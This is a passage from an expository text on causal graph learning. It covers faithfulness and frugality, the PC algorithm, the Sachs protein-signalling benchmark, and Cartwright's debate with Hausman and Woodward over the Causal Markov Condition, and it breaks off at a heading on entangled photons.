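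Both graphs also imply that giving everyone the pill would leave the rate of thrombosis unchanged, but they make different predictions about other interventions. If the triangle is right, preventing pregnancies by some other means would reduce thrombosis, and the pill would raise it among women who can't become pregnant. If the false graph were right, neither would affect the rate of thrombosis. A doctor who relied on the false graph might prescribe the pill for acne to a woman who can't conceive, thinking it carried no risk of clots.

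Spirtes and colleagues find the same structure in Simpson's own example from 1951, where treatment and survival are independent overall but dependent given sex. The only graph that implies exactly this pattern has arrows from treatment and from survival into sex. They would reject that graph because they know what the variables mean, but they would have no reason to reject it if the data columns were unlabelled.

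### Measuring one more variable

Forster and colleagues modify the example by adding a chemical that pregnancy releases into the blood and that causes thrombosis. Suppose that pregnancy raises the chemical by 0.8 and the chemical raises thrombosis by 0.75. The product is still 0.6, so the effects still cancel. The true graph is now Pills → Pregnancy → Chemical → Thrombosis, with a further arrow from pills to thrombosis. The data contain three independencies:

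- pills and the chemical, given pregnancy
- pregnancy and thrombosis, given pills and the chemical
- pills and thrombosis, because of the cancellation

The Faithfulness Condition requires that the data contain no independencies beyond those the graph implies. No graph that fits these data meets this requirement. It implies that two variables with an arrow between them stay dependent whatever else we condition on, so the graph can't join any of the three pairs in the list. That leaves only the row Pills – Pregnancy – Chemical – Thrombosis. Since pills and thrombosis are independent when we condition on nothing, either pregnancy or the chemical must be a collider. If pregnancy were the collider, pills and the chemical would be independent until we conditioned on pregnancy, but they are correlated at −0.4 and become independent when we condition on it. If the chemical were the collider, pregnancy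 and thrombosis would be independent, but their correlation is 0.45.

Someone who knew only these probabilities could work out that the Faithfulness Condition fails. Forster and colleagues call such a failure detectable. With three variables the failure was undetectable, because a false graph met the condition. Measuring the chemical makes the failure detectable because it breaks up a triangle, that is, three variables with an arrow between each pair. Zhang and Spirtes proved in 2008 that a failure can be undetectable only if the true graph contains a triangle.

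### Four principles of economy

The literature offers at least four ways of choosing among the graphs that fit. Here they are from weakest to strongest:

- The Minimality Condition of Spirtes and colleagues: no arrow can be removed without breaking the Causal Markov Condition.
- Pearl's version of minimality: no other graph that fits implies all the same independencies and more besides.
- Frugality, which Forster and colleagues propose: no other graph that fits has fewer arrows.
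- The Faithfulness Condition: the graph implies every independence in the data.

In *How Occam's Razor Provides a Neat Definition of Direct Causation*, Gebharter and Schurz (2014) restate the Minimality Condition as a requirement that every arrow be productive. An arrow X → Y is productive if X and Y are dependent given Y's other parents.

Each principle in the list implies the ones before it. A faithful graph has the fewest possible arrows. A graph with the fewest arrows satisfies Pearl's minimality, because a rival that implied more independencies would need fewer arrows. Pearl's minimality implies the Minimality Condition, because removing an arrow adds an independence. If any graph is faithful to the data, the three stronger principles all select its equivalence class, so either all three are right or all three are wrong.

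In Hesslow's original case, Pearl's minimality and frugality both select the false graph over the true triangle. Pearl's minimality does so because the false graph implies one independence and the triangle implies none, and frugality because the false graph has two arrows rather than three. The Minimality Condition allows the triangle, because deleting any of its arrows would imply an independence that doesn't hold. It also allows the false graph, which isn't the triangle with an arrow missing, because its arrow between pregnancy and thrombosis runs the other way.

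With the chemical included, frugality does better than the Faithfulness Condition, leaving the true graph and one rival, each with four arrows. The rival is Pills → Chemical ← Thrombosis, with arrows from both pills and the chemical to pregnancy. No graph can imply all three independencies, and each of these two implies two. A researcher who knew that pregnancy comes before thrombosis could rule out the rival.

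Forster and colleagues also describe a case in which frugality alone identifies the right class. Intelligence helps people win a Nobel Prize and influences which school they choose. The school teaches them to network, which also helps them win. The graph has the same shape as the one with the chemical, IQ → School → Networking → Prize, plus an arrow from IQ to the prize. Conditioning on the prize, a collider, tends to create a negative correlation between IQ and school. Suppose this correlation exactly offsets the positive effect of IQ on school choice, so that the two are independent given the prize. No graph is then faithful to the data, but the true graph has fewer arrows than any graph outside its class that fits the data. Pearl's minimality also allows a false graph with five arrows, because the only independence that graph implies is the accidental one, which the true graph doesn't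 imply.

| | Pills, pregnancy, thrombosis | With the chemical | Nobel Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimality Condition | True graph and false ones | True graph and false ones | True graph and false ones |
| Pearl's minimality | False graph only | True graph and one rival | True graph and one rival |
| Frugality | False graph only | True graph and one rival | True graph only |
| Faithfulness Condition | False graph only | No graph | No graph |

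(The table counts graphs in the same Markov equivalence class as one.)

Forster and colleagues defend frugality by arguing that each missing arrow is a claim that data could refute. The graph with the fewest arrows contains the most such claims, and they cite Karl Popper's view that scientists should prefer theories that are easier to falsify. Frugality also ranks all the graphs, while faithfulness only sorts them into two groups. But frugality can give a wrong answer where the Faithfulness Condition gives no answer. For example, if the five-arrow graph in the Nobel example were true, frugality would discard it. Forster and colleagues accept this risk, and say that the choice depends partly on whether one would rather accept a false graph or miss a true one. Popper's argument is a good reason to test the frugal graph first but a weaker reason to believe it, since in Hesslow's original case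 the frugal graph passes every test on the data and is still wrong.

### Wet pavements that cause rain

The Minimality Condition is the most cautious of the four, but a minimal graph can still be absurd. We can build a minimal graph from any ordering of the variables. For each variable in turn, we find the smallest set of earlier variables that screens it off from the other earlier ones, and draw an arrow to it from each member of that set. Every arrow therefore runs from an earlier variable to a later one, so the ordering determines its direction.

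In the blog post *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal*, Zack Davis (2023) applies the procedure to records of rain, a sprinkler, and whether a pavement was wet and slippery. With the order rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery, the procedure draws arrows from rain and the sprinkler to wet, and from wet to slippery. With the order wet, sprinkler, slippery, rain, it draws arrows from wet to each of the other three variables and from the sprinkler to rain, so in this graph wet pavements and sprinklers cause rain.

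Both graphs give the same probability for every combination of rain, sprinkler and wet pavement. Suppose that it rains on a quarter of days and the sprinkler runs on one day in seven, independently of the rain. The pavement gets wet with probability 0.98 if both happen, 0.9 with rain alone, 0.8 with the sprinkler alone and 0.01 with neither, so it is wet on 32 per cent of days. If somebody now keeps the pavement dry with a tarpaulin, the probability of rain stays at 25 per cent in the sensible graph. In the absurd graph no arrow points into wet, so forcing the pavement to be dry has the same result as finding it dry, and the probability of rain falls to about 3 per cent.

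The stronger principles would prevent this mistake. Rain and the sprinkler are independent, and only the sensible graph implies this. The sensible graph also has three arrows, while the absurd graph has four. For the absurd graph to be true, the effects along its arrows among wet, sprinkler and rain would have to cancel exactly, as in Hesslow's triangle.

We can also avoid the mistake by putting the variables in the right order. Spirtes and colleagues cite a theorem from Pearl's 1988 book for variables whose order in time is known. If every combination of values has positive probability, exactly one graph that respects the order satisfies both the Causal Markov Condition and the Minimality Condition. The graph is unique because if two sets of earlier variables each screen off a variable from the rest, so do the variables common to both sets, and each variable therefore has a single smallest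 set of parents. For this graph to be the causal one, causes must also come before their effects and the data must include every common cause.

In Hesslow's case the time order is pills, pregnancy, thrombosis. Pregnancy depends on pills, so the graph needs an arrow from pills to pregnancy. Thrombosis depends on pills given pregnancy and on pregnancy given pills, so it needs an arrow from each. This gives the true triangle, which the Faithfulness Condition and frugality had excluded. But the theorem requires a time order, which a survey that records income and health on the same day doesn't provide. It also gives the wrong graph when a common cause is unmeasured. If nobody records air pressure, for example, the theorem's unique graph has an arrow from the fall of a barometer's needle to the storm, because the needle falls before the storm and the two are correlated.

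### When one cause determines another

Pearl's theorem assumes that the true graph is minimal. Zhang and Spirtes (2011), in *Intervention, determinism, and the causal minimality condition*, argue that this assumption is more than a preference for simple graphs, because it follows from Woodward's account of causation, given the Causal Markov Condition and positive probabilities for all combinations of values. Woodward defines X as a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change the probabilities of Y while we hold every other variable in the graph fixed.

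Suppose we could remove an arrow X → Y without breaking the Causal Markov Condition. Then Y would be independent of X given Y's other parents. By the truncated factorisation, changing X while holding the other variables fixed would not change the probabilities of Y. So X would not be a direct cause of Y, and the arrow should not have been in the graph. In the opposite direction, Gebharter and Schurz prove that if the Causal Markov Condition and the Minimality Condition hold and suitable interventions are available, the arrows in the graph correspond exactly to the direct causes in Woodward's sense.

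The derivation needs positive probabilities because records contain no information about combinations that never occur. In the gas grill example, the flame needs both the gas and the igniter. Suppose the cook presses the igniter exactly when the gas is on. The records then show a flame exactly when the gas is on, so once we know whether the gas is on, knowing about the igniter doesn't help us predict the flame. We could delete the arrow from igniter to flame and the graph would still fit. But the igniter is a direct cause of the flame, because if somebody kept it off while the gas was on, there would be no flame. The true graph therefore includes the arrow and is not minimal.

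Spirtes and colleagues had already given an example of a graph that can't satisfy the Minimality Condition if one of its variables is an exact function of another. The problem arises in machine learning too, since each activation in a neural network is normally an exact function of earlier ones. Zhang and Spirtes still think the interventionist account gives a practical reason to use the condition in such cases. They also think the right way to judge a method depends on how people will use its graph for counterfactual reasoning. The minimal graph of the grill predicts dinner well enough as long as the cook keeps his habit, but it would mislead a repairman who wanted to know what happens if the igniter breaks.

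### How often do effects cancel?

Spirtes and colleagues defend the Faithfulness Condition by arguing that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. In Hesslow's triangle, a is the effect of pills on pregnancy, b is the effect of pregnancy on thrombosis, and c is the direct effect of pills on thrombosis. The direct and indirect effects cancel only if c = −ab. The values that satisfy this equation form a surface in a three-dimensional space, and a surface has no volume. If the coefficients come from a smooth distribution, the probability of exact cancellation is therefore zero. Spirtes and colleagues prove that the same holds for any acyclic linear model. They expect a similar result for variables with a finite number of values, but do not prove it.

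The proof concerns exact probabilities, but researchers have only samples. Suppose the direct effect of the pill is 0.35 instead of 0.3. The pill's correlation with thrombosis is then 0.05, and the Faithfulness Condition holds. But in a sample of 400 women, the standard error of the correlation is also about 0.05. A conventional significance test would miss the correlation about five times in six, and a researcher who took the missing correlation for a real independence would again conclude that thrombosis causes pregnancy. She would need about 3,100 women to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation.

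Near-cancellations aren't rare. If a, b and c are each equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the total effect c + ab falls within 0.05 of zero about 5 per cent of the time. Larger graphs have many more places where this can happen. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and for each pair there are 256 sets of other variables to condition on, which makes 11,520 possible independencies. Caroline Uhler and colleagues, and the philosopher Holly Andersen, distinguish near-cancellations from exact ones. Forster and colleagues accept that near-cancellations may do just as much harm to causal inference. They also cite simulations by Raskutti and Uhler which suggest that frugality helps especially when data are limited and noisy, because the Faithfulness Condition is very sensitive to mistakes about single independencies. But finding the graph with the fewest arrows can mean considering every ordering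 of the variables, and ten variables have more than 3.6 million orderings. Search algorithms therefore often rely on the Faithfulness Condition despite its weaknesses.

The argument from coincidence also assumes that the coefficients are unrelated. This seems reasonable for the pill, since nobody chose its effect on blood clots to match the risks of pregnancy, but it isn't reasonable for systems that evolved or were built to keep something constant. For example, body temperature hardly varies with the weather, because sweating and shivering offset the heat and the cold. Someone who looked only for correlations might conclude that the weather has no effect on body temperature.

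A perfect thermostat is an even worse case. Cold weather lowers the temperature of a house, but it also makes the furnace burn more fuel, which raises the temperature by the same amount. Since the house stays at 20°C, its temperature is independent of both the weather and the fuel. A graph with a single arrow, from weather to fuel, fits these records. All four principles rule out the true graph. Even the Minimality Condition does, because the graph still fits after we delete the arrows into the indoor temperature. We would then infer from the records that the furnace doesn't heat the house, although switching it off on a cold day would show that it does.

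## Proteins in immune cells: learning the graph of a complex system

A human T cell, a type of white blood cell, responds to infection through a network of molecules that switch one another on and off. Biologists usually work out such networks a few molecules at a time. In *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, Sachs, Perez and colleagues (2005) tried to learn the graph of 11 molecules at once from measurements on thousands of single cells. Their data have become a standard test for methods that learn causal graphs, partly because biologists already thought they knew most of the correct graph.

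### Eleven molecules and nine experiments

Nine of the molecules are proteins (Raf, Mek, Erk, Akt, PKA, PKC, PLCγ, p38 and Jnk) and two are lipids (PIP2 and PIP3). Many of the proteins pass on a signal by attaching a phosphate group to the next protein. In one well-known pathway, Raf activates Mek, which activates Erk. Sachs and colleagues measured the molecules by flow cytometry. In this method, fluorescent antibodies attach to the molecules and a machine reads their brightness one cell at a time, which gives 11 numbers per cell.

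They ran nine experiments:

- two in which they stimulated the cells in a general way
- five in which they added an inhibitor to stimulated cells, aimed at Akt, PKC, PIP2, Mek, or an unmeasured enzyme that helps activate Akt
- two in which they activated PKC or PKA directly

Fifteen minutes after stimulation they fixed the cells chemically, which stops all reactions. Each cell is therefore a single snapshot.

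### The PC algorithm on four variables

The simplest way to learn a graph from such data uses only independencies. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, does this in four steps. It can be applied, for example, to records of rain, a sprinkler, and whether a pavement was wet and slippery.

1. Join all six pairs of variables with plain lines.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent, first without conditioning on anything, then given one neighbouring variable, then given two, and so on. Rain and the sprinkler are independent from the start. Rain and slippery are independent given wet, and so are the sprinkler and slippery. Three lines remain, and all of them end at wet.
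3. Find the colliders. If two unjoined variables share a neighbour, the neighbour is a collider if we made them independent without conditioning on it. We didn't need to condition on wet to separate rain from the sprinkler, so the arrows are Rain → Wet ← Sprinkler.
4. Work out which other directions follow. If the last arrow ran from slippery to wet, wet would also be a collider between rain and slippery. But we had to condition on wet to separate those two, so the arrow must run from wet to slippery.

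This recovers the true graph, and no other graph implies the same independencies. The method assumes the Causal Markov Condition, the Faithfulness Condition, causal sufficiency and no cycles, and it needs enough data for the independence tests to give correct results.

Some lines often stay undirected. Suppose we measure only Raf, Mek and Erk, and find that Raf and Erk are independent given Mek. Step 2 leaves Raf – Mek – Erk, and we find no collider in step 3. Raf → Mek → Erk, Raf ← Mek ← Erk and Raf ← Mek → Erk all fit. These three graphs form a Markov equivalence class, so more data of the same kind won't help us choose among them.

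An experiment will distinguish these graphs. If we inhibit Mek and only Erk changes, the first chain is right. If only Raf changes, the reversed chain is right, and if both change, Mek causes both. Once we know the direction of one edge, step 4 can also determine the direction of others, so a few interventions can be enough for a large graph.

Sachs and colleagues saw how much interventions matter when they ran their own search on 1,200 cells without any interventional data. It found ten connections, all undirected. Eight of them matched the literature, but the search missed ten others reported there.

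### Seventeen arrows

For the full data, Sachs and colleagues searched for graphs with a high Bayesian score instead of using the PC algorithm. The score rises with a graph's fit to the data and falls with its complexity. Nobody can score every candidate, because 11 variables allow about 3.1 × 10²² acyclic graphs (Mooij and Heskes, 2013, *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data*).

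*FASK with Interventional Knowledge Recovers Edges from the Sachs Model* (Ramsey and Andrews, 2018) describes how Sachs and colleagues learned their graph. After excluding extreme measurements and sorting the rest into three levels, they had data on 5,400 cells. They started from a random graph and added, removed or reversed one arrow at a time, usually keeping a change only if it improved the score. They repeated this search 500 times and kept the arrows that appeared in at least 85 per cent of the resulting graphs.

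The final graph has 17 arrows. Fifteen of them join pairs already connected in the literature, though one of these, between PLCγ and PIP3, points the wrong way. The other two, PKC → PKA and Erk → Akt, were not well established, but Sachs and colleagues found a report of each, one in rat heart cells and the other in colon cancer cells. The search missed three well-established arrows: PIP2 → PKC, PLCγ → PKC and PIP3 → Akt. The result is impressive for a method that used no prior knowledge of the pathways, although it did use information about which molecule each reagent acts on.

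A table of correlations would have been much less useful, because most pairs of these molecules are correlated. For example, p38 and Jnk are correlated, but the graph has no arrow between them and instead shows PKC and PKA influencing both. A biologist who wants to lower Jnk activity can infer that inhibiting p38 shouldn't help, while acting on PKC or PKA might. The graph also offers an explanation of why Raf and Erk are related, namely that Raf acts on Erk through Mek.

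Sachs and colleagues tested one such prediction. Erk is correlated with both Akt and PKA, but in their graph the arrows run from Erk to Akt and from PKA to Erk. Blocking Erk should therefore change Akt but not PKA. None of the nine experiments had acted directly on Erk, so this was a new intervention. They blocked each of the two forms of Erk with small interfering RNA, which stops a cell from making a chosen protein. When they blocked Erk1, phosphorylated Akt fell to about its level in unstimulated cells (p < 0.0001), while PKA showed no significant change (p = 0.28). Blocking Erk2 had no effect on Akt. The graph could not have predicted this difference, because the data combine both forms of Erk in one variable.

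The search also needed many cells, measured individually. With only 420 cells, its accuracy fell by 11 arrows. It fell by another five when Sachs and colleagues replaced these cells with 420 averages over groups of cells, like the measurements from older laboratory methods. They suggest that the population may contain different kinds of cells, and that averaging hides their differences.

### Feedback, inhibitors and hidden molecules

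Signalling networks contain many feedback loops, but the search considered only acyclic graphs, which must omit at least one arrow from every loop. Sachs and colleagues think this is the most likely reason for the three missing arrows. The missing arrow from PIP3 to Akt is a plausible example, since *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) discusses evidence that Akt may indirectly inhibit PIP3 production.

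The Raf–Mek–Erk pathway looks simple in textbooks, but it is also hard to reconcile with these data. Mooij and Heskes point out that inhibiting Mek strongly changes the level of Raf, so by the reasoning above, the arrow should run from Mek to Raf. If Raf also activates Mek, as biologists believe, the two form a loop. Alternatively, the inhibitor may affect Raf by acting on molecules other than Mek. Eaton and Murphy concluded in 2007 that most of the reagents in these experiments probably hit several targets.

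Mek and Erk show almost no dependence in the data, even though Mek activates Erk. If the arrow from Mek to Erk is real, this violates the Faithfulness Condition, and the PC algorithm would remove the line between them in step 2. Ramsey and Andrews found the same independence within each experimental condition, and their own algorithm missed the arrow.

The inhibitors also don't fit the definition of an intervention. The Mek inhibitor changes what Mek does to other molecules and mostly leaves the arrows into Mek in place. Sachs and colleagues dealt with this by replacing the measured levels of inhibited molecules with "low" and those of activated molecules with "high". Mooij and Heskes kept the measurements and let the equations for the targeted molecule's children change, which seems closer to the chemistry.

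Unmeasured molecules are harmless if they only lie between a cause and its effect. PKC, for example, probably affects Jnk through enzymes that nobody measured, and the graph has an arrow from PKC to Jnk. The variables can also be narrower than their names suggest. PKC acts on Mek through Raf, but the search drew an arrow straight from PKC to Mek. This happened because the antibody detects phosphate at only one place on Raf, and PKC also acts through two others. An unmeasured common cause is more serious. According to Ramsey and Andrews, biologists often say that Erk and Akt have at least one. The experiment with interfering RNA is evidence that Erk1 affects Akt, but it doesn't show how much of their correlation comes from that effect.

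Measurements over time could help with feedback. A loop between Raf and Mek disappears if we treat Raf now, Mek a minute later and Raf a minute after that as three variables. Manten, Casolo and colleagues (2025), in *An Asymmetric Independence Model for Causal Discovery on Path Spaces*, prove a version of the Markov condition for systems that change continuously and may contain loops. Their independence relations are between the past of one variable and the future of another, so time order helps determine an arrow's direction. But their method needs recordings of a system as it changes, which flow cytometry on fixed cells can't provide.

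### Which graph is the right answer?

Researchers usually judge a new method by comparing its graph with the biologists' graph, but they don't all use the same version. Mooij and Heskes count 18 expected arrows. *Multi-Domain Sampling With Applications to Structural Inference of Bayesian Networks* (2011) uses 20, adding PKC → PKA and Erk → Akt. This choice favours the original study, because Sachs and colleagues looked for reports of these two arrows after their search had found them. The biologists' graph also contains a two-way relation, which an acyclic graph can't represent. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) gives this as a likely reason why studies often differ by one or two edges.

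Ramsey and Andrews score the original graph against a reference graph with 20 arrows, and find that it joins 85 per cent of the pairs joined in the reference and no others. Their own algorithm, which uses the skewness of the measurements to find directions, joins 80 per cent of the reference pairs, and 84 per cent of the pairs it joins are correct. They also score nine other published graphs. One contains 90 per cent of the reference pairs, but it was built by using the reference graph to choose which pairs to join. Another contains 85 per cent but has no directions. The other seven contain between 30 and 50 per cent, and none gets more than 42 per cent of the directions right.

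A low score could mean that a method is bad or that the reference is wrong for these cells. Mooij and Heskes compared how well different graphs explain the data, using a measure on which lower values are better. Under a linear model, the value is 96,500 for the biologists' graph, 92,000 for the graph of Sachs and colleagues, and 83,700 for Mooij and Heskes's own best acyclic graph. Allowing loops lowers their value to 80,400. Their graphs have an advantage because Mooij and Heskes searched for the lowest value, but the biologists' graph does worst under every model they tried.

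Mooij and Heskes also found that 848 measurements of Raf and Mek appear under two different experiments in the published data. Their analysis supports several feedback loops, but the strengths of the effects are often not identifiable once the model allows loops. A biologist could therefore use such a graph to predict which molecules a new inhibitor will affect, but often not by how much.

*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) warns against simply treating the Sachs network as the truth, but the network remains a standard benchmark. To make its results comparable with earlier ones, *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses the network and assumes an acyclic graph without hidden common causes, despite the known feedback. Such comparisons mainly measure agreement with a particular summary of the biology.

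### Ten tests for 76,580 independencies

We can also test a proposed graph directly by checking the independencies it implies. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues, 2025) does this for a version of the biologists' graph with 16 edges, including a double-headed arrow for an unmeasured common cause of PIP2 and PIP3. The graph implies 76,580 independencies, but most follow from others.

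One way to find a sufficient set is to order the molecules so that causes come before effects, then test whether each molecule, given its parents, is independent of the other molecules before it. The first molecule has nothing before it, so 11 molecules need ten tests. The double-headed arrow changes only the test for PIP2, which must also condition on PIP3 because PLCγ, the only visible parent of PIP2, doesn't screen it off from PIP3. Graphs with many hidden common causes can need far more tests, and the main contribution of Jeong and colleagues is an algorithm that lists the tests efficiently.

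They ran the ten tests on 853 cells, and three failed at the usual threshold of 0.05:

- Raf should be independent of four other molecules given PKA and PKC (p = 0.036).
- Jnk should be independent of six others given PKA and PKC (p = 0.002).
- Erk should be independent of eight others given Mek and PKA (p < 0.001).

The Raf result is weak evidence against the graph, because even if the graph were right and the tests were independent, there would be a 40 per cent chance of at least one failure among ten. But the results for Jnk and Erk remain significant at a threshold of 0.005, which corrects for the number of tests. The Erk test may have failed because Akt is one of the eight molecules and this version of the graph has no arrow from Erk to Akt, which the RNA experiment supported.

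Like any test of the Causal Markov Condition, these tests can reveal a missing arrow but not an unnecessary one, so the arrow from Mek to Erk passes whether or not the two are related in the data. Small samples also make it easier for a wrong graph to pass. Few real graphs are perfect, so a researcher needs a way to decide how many failures are too many. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) compares the number of failures with the number after shuffling the graph's variable names. If the original graph does no better than the shuffled ones, there is little reason to trust its arrows.

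### Simulated data and real machines

Researchers also test their methods on simulated data, where they know the graph because they chose it. But simulated data can contain clues to the graph that real data lack. Suppose that X → Y → Z, each effect has a strength of 1, and each variable gets independent noise with a variance of 1. Then X, Y and Z have variances of 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance gives their causal order.

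Alexander Reisach and colleagues showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) that many common simulations have this property. They sorted the variables by variance and regressed each one on those before it, and this simple method did about as well as several sophisticated algorithms. When they rescaled the variables to have equal variance, those algorithms did much worse. In real data, a variable's variance depends on its units. In flow cytometry, for example, a brighter dye gives a larger variance without changing what causes what.

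CausalBench, which Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses real data from more than 200,000 cells in which researchers had reduced the activity of individual genes. Nobody knows the full graph of these genes, so part of the evaluation checks whether reducing the activity of the gene at the start of a proposed arrow changes the activity of the gene at its end. In the initial comparison, many methods performed poorly with so many genes, and methods that used the interventions did no better overall than those that didn't. In theory, interventions should help, as they did for Sachs and colleagues, so the existing algorithms probably used them poorly.

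For Causal Chambers (2025), Juan Gamella, Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann instead built two computer-controlled devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, whose causal graphs follow from well-understood physics. In the wind tunnel, for example, fans and a hatch affect the air pressure, which barometers measure. The measurements contain real noise. A researcher who doubts an arrow in the graph can change the speed of a fan and see which readings change.

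## A chemical factory and entangled particles: where the condition is said to fail

In the T-cell data, Erk depended on molecules that its parents should have screened off, and the natural conclusion was that the graph lacked an arrow. That conclusion assumes the Causal Markov Condition. If the condition can fail for a correctly drawn graph, a failed test may not mean that anything is missing, and a search algorithm may add arrows where there is no causal relation.

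### A factory that makes a chemical and a pollutant

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has used the example of a chemical factory since 1993. Each run of the factory's process produces a useful chemical with probability 0.8. It produces a pollutant exactly when it produces the chemical, and the two go into separate tanks. Neither substance causes the other, and the process is their only common cause. The graph is therefore Chemical ← Process → Pollutant, and the Causal Markov Condition implies that the two substances are independent given that the process ran.

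| On runs of the process | Both | Chemical only | Pollutant only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the condition held | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| In the factory | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

When the process runs, the pollutant appears with probability 0.8. Finding the chemical raises that probability to 1, so the process doesn't screen off its effects from each other. An inspector who trusted the condition would have to add an arrow, perhaps from the chemical to the pollutant. He would then predict that removing the chemical before it reaches its tank would prevent the pollution, but the pollutant would still appear on 80 per cent of runs.

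Hausman and Woodward reply that the graph has probably left out an event. The process might set off a reaction with probability 0.8, and that reaction might always produce both substances. Once we know whether the reaction occurred, knowing whether the chemical was produced doesn't help us predict the pollutant. Another reply is that "the process ran" is too coarse a description. The exact temperature and the purity of the ingredients might determine what each run produces. Either way, the added detail fully determines whether each substance is produced, and a cause that fully determines its effects always screens them off from each other.

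These replies work for an older example. Wesley Salmon, who proposed the first cases of this kind in the 1970s, imagined a beginner at pool who sinks the 8-ball half the time. The balls are placed so that whenever he sinks it, the cue ball drops into another pocket. The two results remain correlated if we know only that the balls collided, but knowing the exact speed and angle of the collision screens off one from the other.

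In *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (2007, first published in 2002), Cartwright replies that she never assumed an intermediate event. In her factory, the process produces both substances directly and by chance. Anyone who insists that there must be a hidden reaction or a finer description is assuming that common causes always screen off their effects, which is the point in dispute.

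Cartwright is right that the condition isn't true by definition, and the fictional factory is enough to show this. But the example isn't evidence that the condition fails in chemistry, because in a real plant the most likely explanation by far would be a reaction that yields both substances. Glymour (2007), in *Nancy Cartwright and Bayes Net Methods*, is much harsher and calls all her criticisms of these methods false or at best fractionally true.

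Radioactive decay is a better example, because physics gives us a reason to believe that the outcome is a matter of chance. An unstable particle at rest may split into two fragments that fly off in opposite directions. On the usual interpretation of quantum theory, nothing about the particle beforehand determines when it will split or in which direction the fragments will go. Someone who already knew everything about the particle would therefore still learn, from detecting one fragment on the left, that the other is almost certainly on the right. Schurz (2017), in *Interactive Causes*, treats such decay as the main counterexample to screening off by common causes and proposes a weaker version of the Causal Markov Condition that allows for it.

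### Must every effect have its own handle?

Hausman and Woodward also have a general argument, that anyone who thinks of causes as handles on their effects must accept the condition. It can be reconstructed with three premises:

- If X doesn't cause Y, intervening on X doesn't change the probabilities of Y.
- Each mechanism can be changed without changing the others. This is modularity, and it means that someone can set X from outside while the rest of the system works as before.
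- Once the parents of X are fixed, any variation left in X comes from influences that have nothing to do with the causes of other variables. It therefore acts like a series of interventions on X.

The third premise implies that when the parents of X are fixed, the remaining variation in X is as good as an intervention. The first premise implies that any Y that isn't a descendant of X doesn't respond to this variation. So X and Y are independent given the parents of X, as the Causal Markov Condition requires.

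The factory conflicts with the third premise. When the process runs, chance determines whether the chemical appears, but the same chance event also determines whether the pollutant appears, so it isn't like an intervention on the chemical alone. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, argue that any violation of the condition goes against widely shared expectations of this kind. These include the expectations that correlations don't arise spontaneously and that how variables depend on one another with interventions is connected to how they do so without them.

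Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, thinks that modularity is far too strong, and she separates two versions of it. In the first, a system could exist in which one effect has a fixed value and all the other causal laws stay the same. In the second, every effect already has its own cause, which can push it to any value and affects other things only through it. Her target is the second version, and her counterexample is a toaster. When the toast is done, a lever moves, which pushes the rack open and breaks the heating circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so in a working toaster nothing can move the rack without the lever, yet the lever obviously causes the rack to move. She adds that if causation required modularity, either nobody could build a bomb that can't be defused, or the steps inside such a bomb wouldn't count as causes and effects.

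One could unbolt the rack and move it by hand. Cartwright would reply that this changes the machine, and that the bolt is part of the reason why the toaster obeys the causal laws it does, not a further cause within it. This reply works if every effect needs a cause of its own in the existing machine. But an intervention in Pearl's sense replaces one equation with a constant, which requires only the other version of modularity, and unbolting the rack is a reasonable example of such an intervention. Cartwright sees no reason why a suitable alternative system should always be possible, but the toaster is not a case where one is impossible.

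The toaster also satisfies the Causal Markov Condition. Once we know that the lever has moved, the position of the rack is certain, and no other information could help us predict it. The same holds for any machine in which earlier parts exactly determine later ones, including a neural network. A system can therefore satisfy the condition even if we cannot intervene on some of its effects separately.

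Cartwright, following the philosopher Arthur Fine, argues that defenders of modularity have confused a good test for causation with part of what causation is. Modular systems are easy to experiment on, but experiments are possible without modularity. Suppose we want to know how much Y rises for each unit of X. The only dial we have raises X by 2 units per turn, and it also affects Y by another route. One turn raises Y by 10. If we know that the other route contributes 4, the effect of X is (10 − 4)/2 = 3 per unit. In a modular system we could find a dial that affects Y only through X, but we would still have to know that it has no other effect on Y.

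Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, concede that Cartwright exposed gaps in their original argument, and rebuild it. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, still rejects the rebuilt argument. She objects that its premise is that a relation which passes a certain kind of test is causal, not that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. She also argues that the proof is invalid and that the kind of testability Hausman and Woodward want is available without the Causal Markov Condition.

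Steel (2006), in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, agrees that the proof is invalid and adds that its conclusion is weaker than the condition. He finds two faults in how Hausman and Woodward state modularity. First, their version concerns variables in pairs, while the condition requires each variable to be independent of all its non-descendants together. A variable can be independent of each of two others but not of both together. For example, if a bell rings whenever two fair coins match, neither coin alone helps us predict the bell, but the two together determine whether it rings. Second, their interventions break the arrows into a variable, so what happens when someone sets the chemical by hand doesn't determine how the chemical and the pollutant vary when nobody interferes.

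Steel thinks that a reformulated premise can make the argument valid, but doubts that it would then tell us anything substantially new about why the condition holds. This seems right, because Pearl and Verma had already proved that the condition follows if the variation left in each variable is independent of the variation left in the others. The appeal to manipulation doesn't establish this independence, though it does explain why a failure of the condition would be so puzzling. In a real factory, such a failure would be a good reason to look for a hidden reaction.

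Cartwright accepts another thesis from the 1999 paper, that an equation expresses a causal law if it still holds under interventions on the variables on its right-hand side. She points to proofs of this thesis. Experimenters can therefore establish individual arrows without first settling whether the Causal Markov Condition is always true.

### Entangled photons

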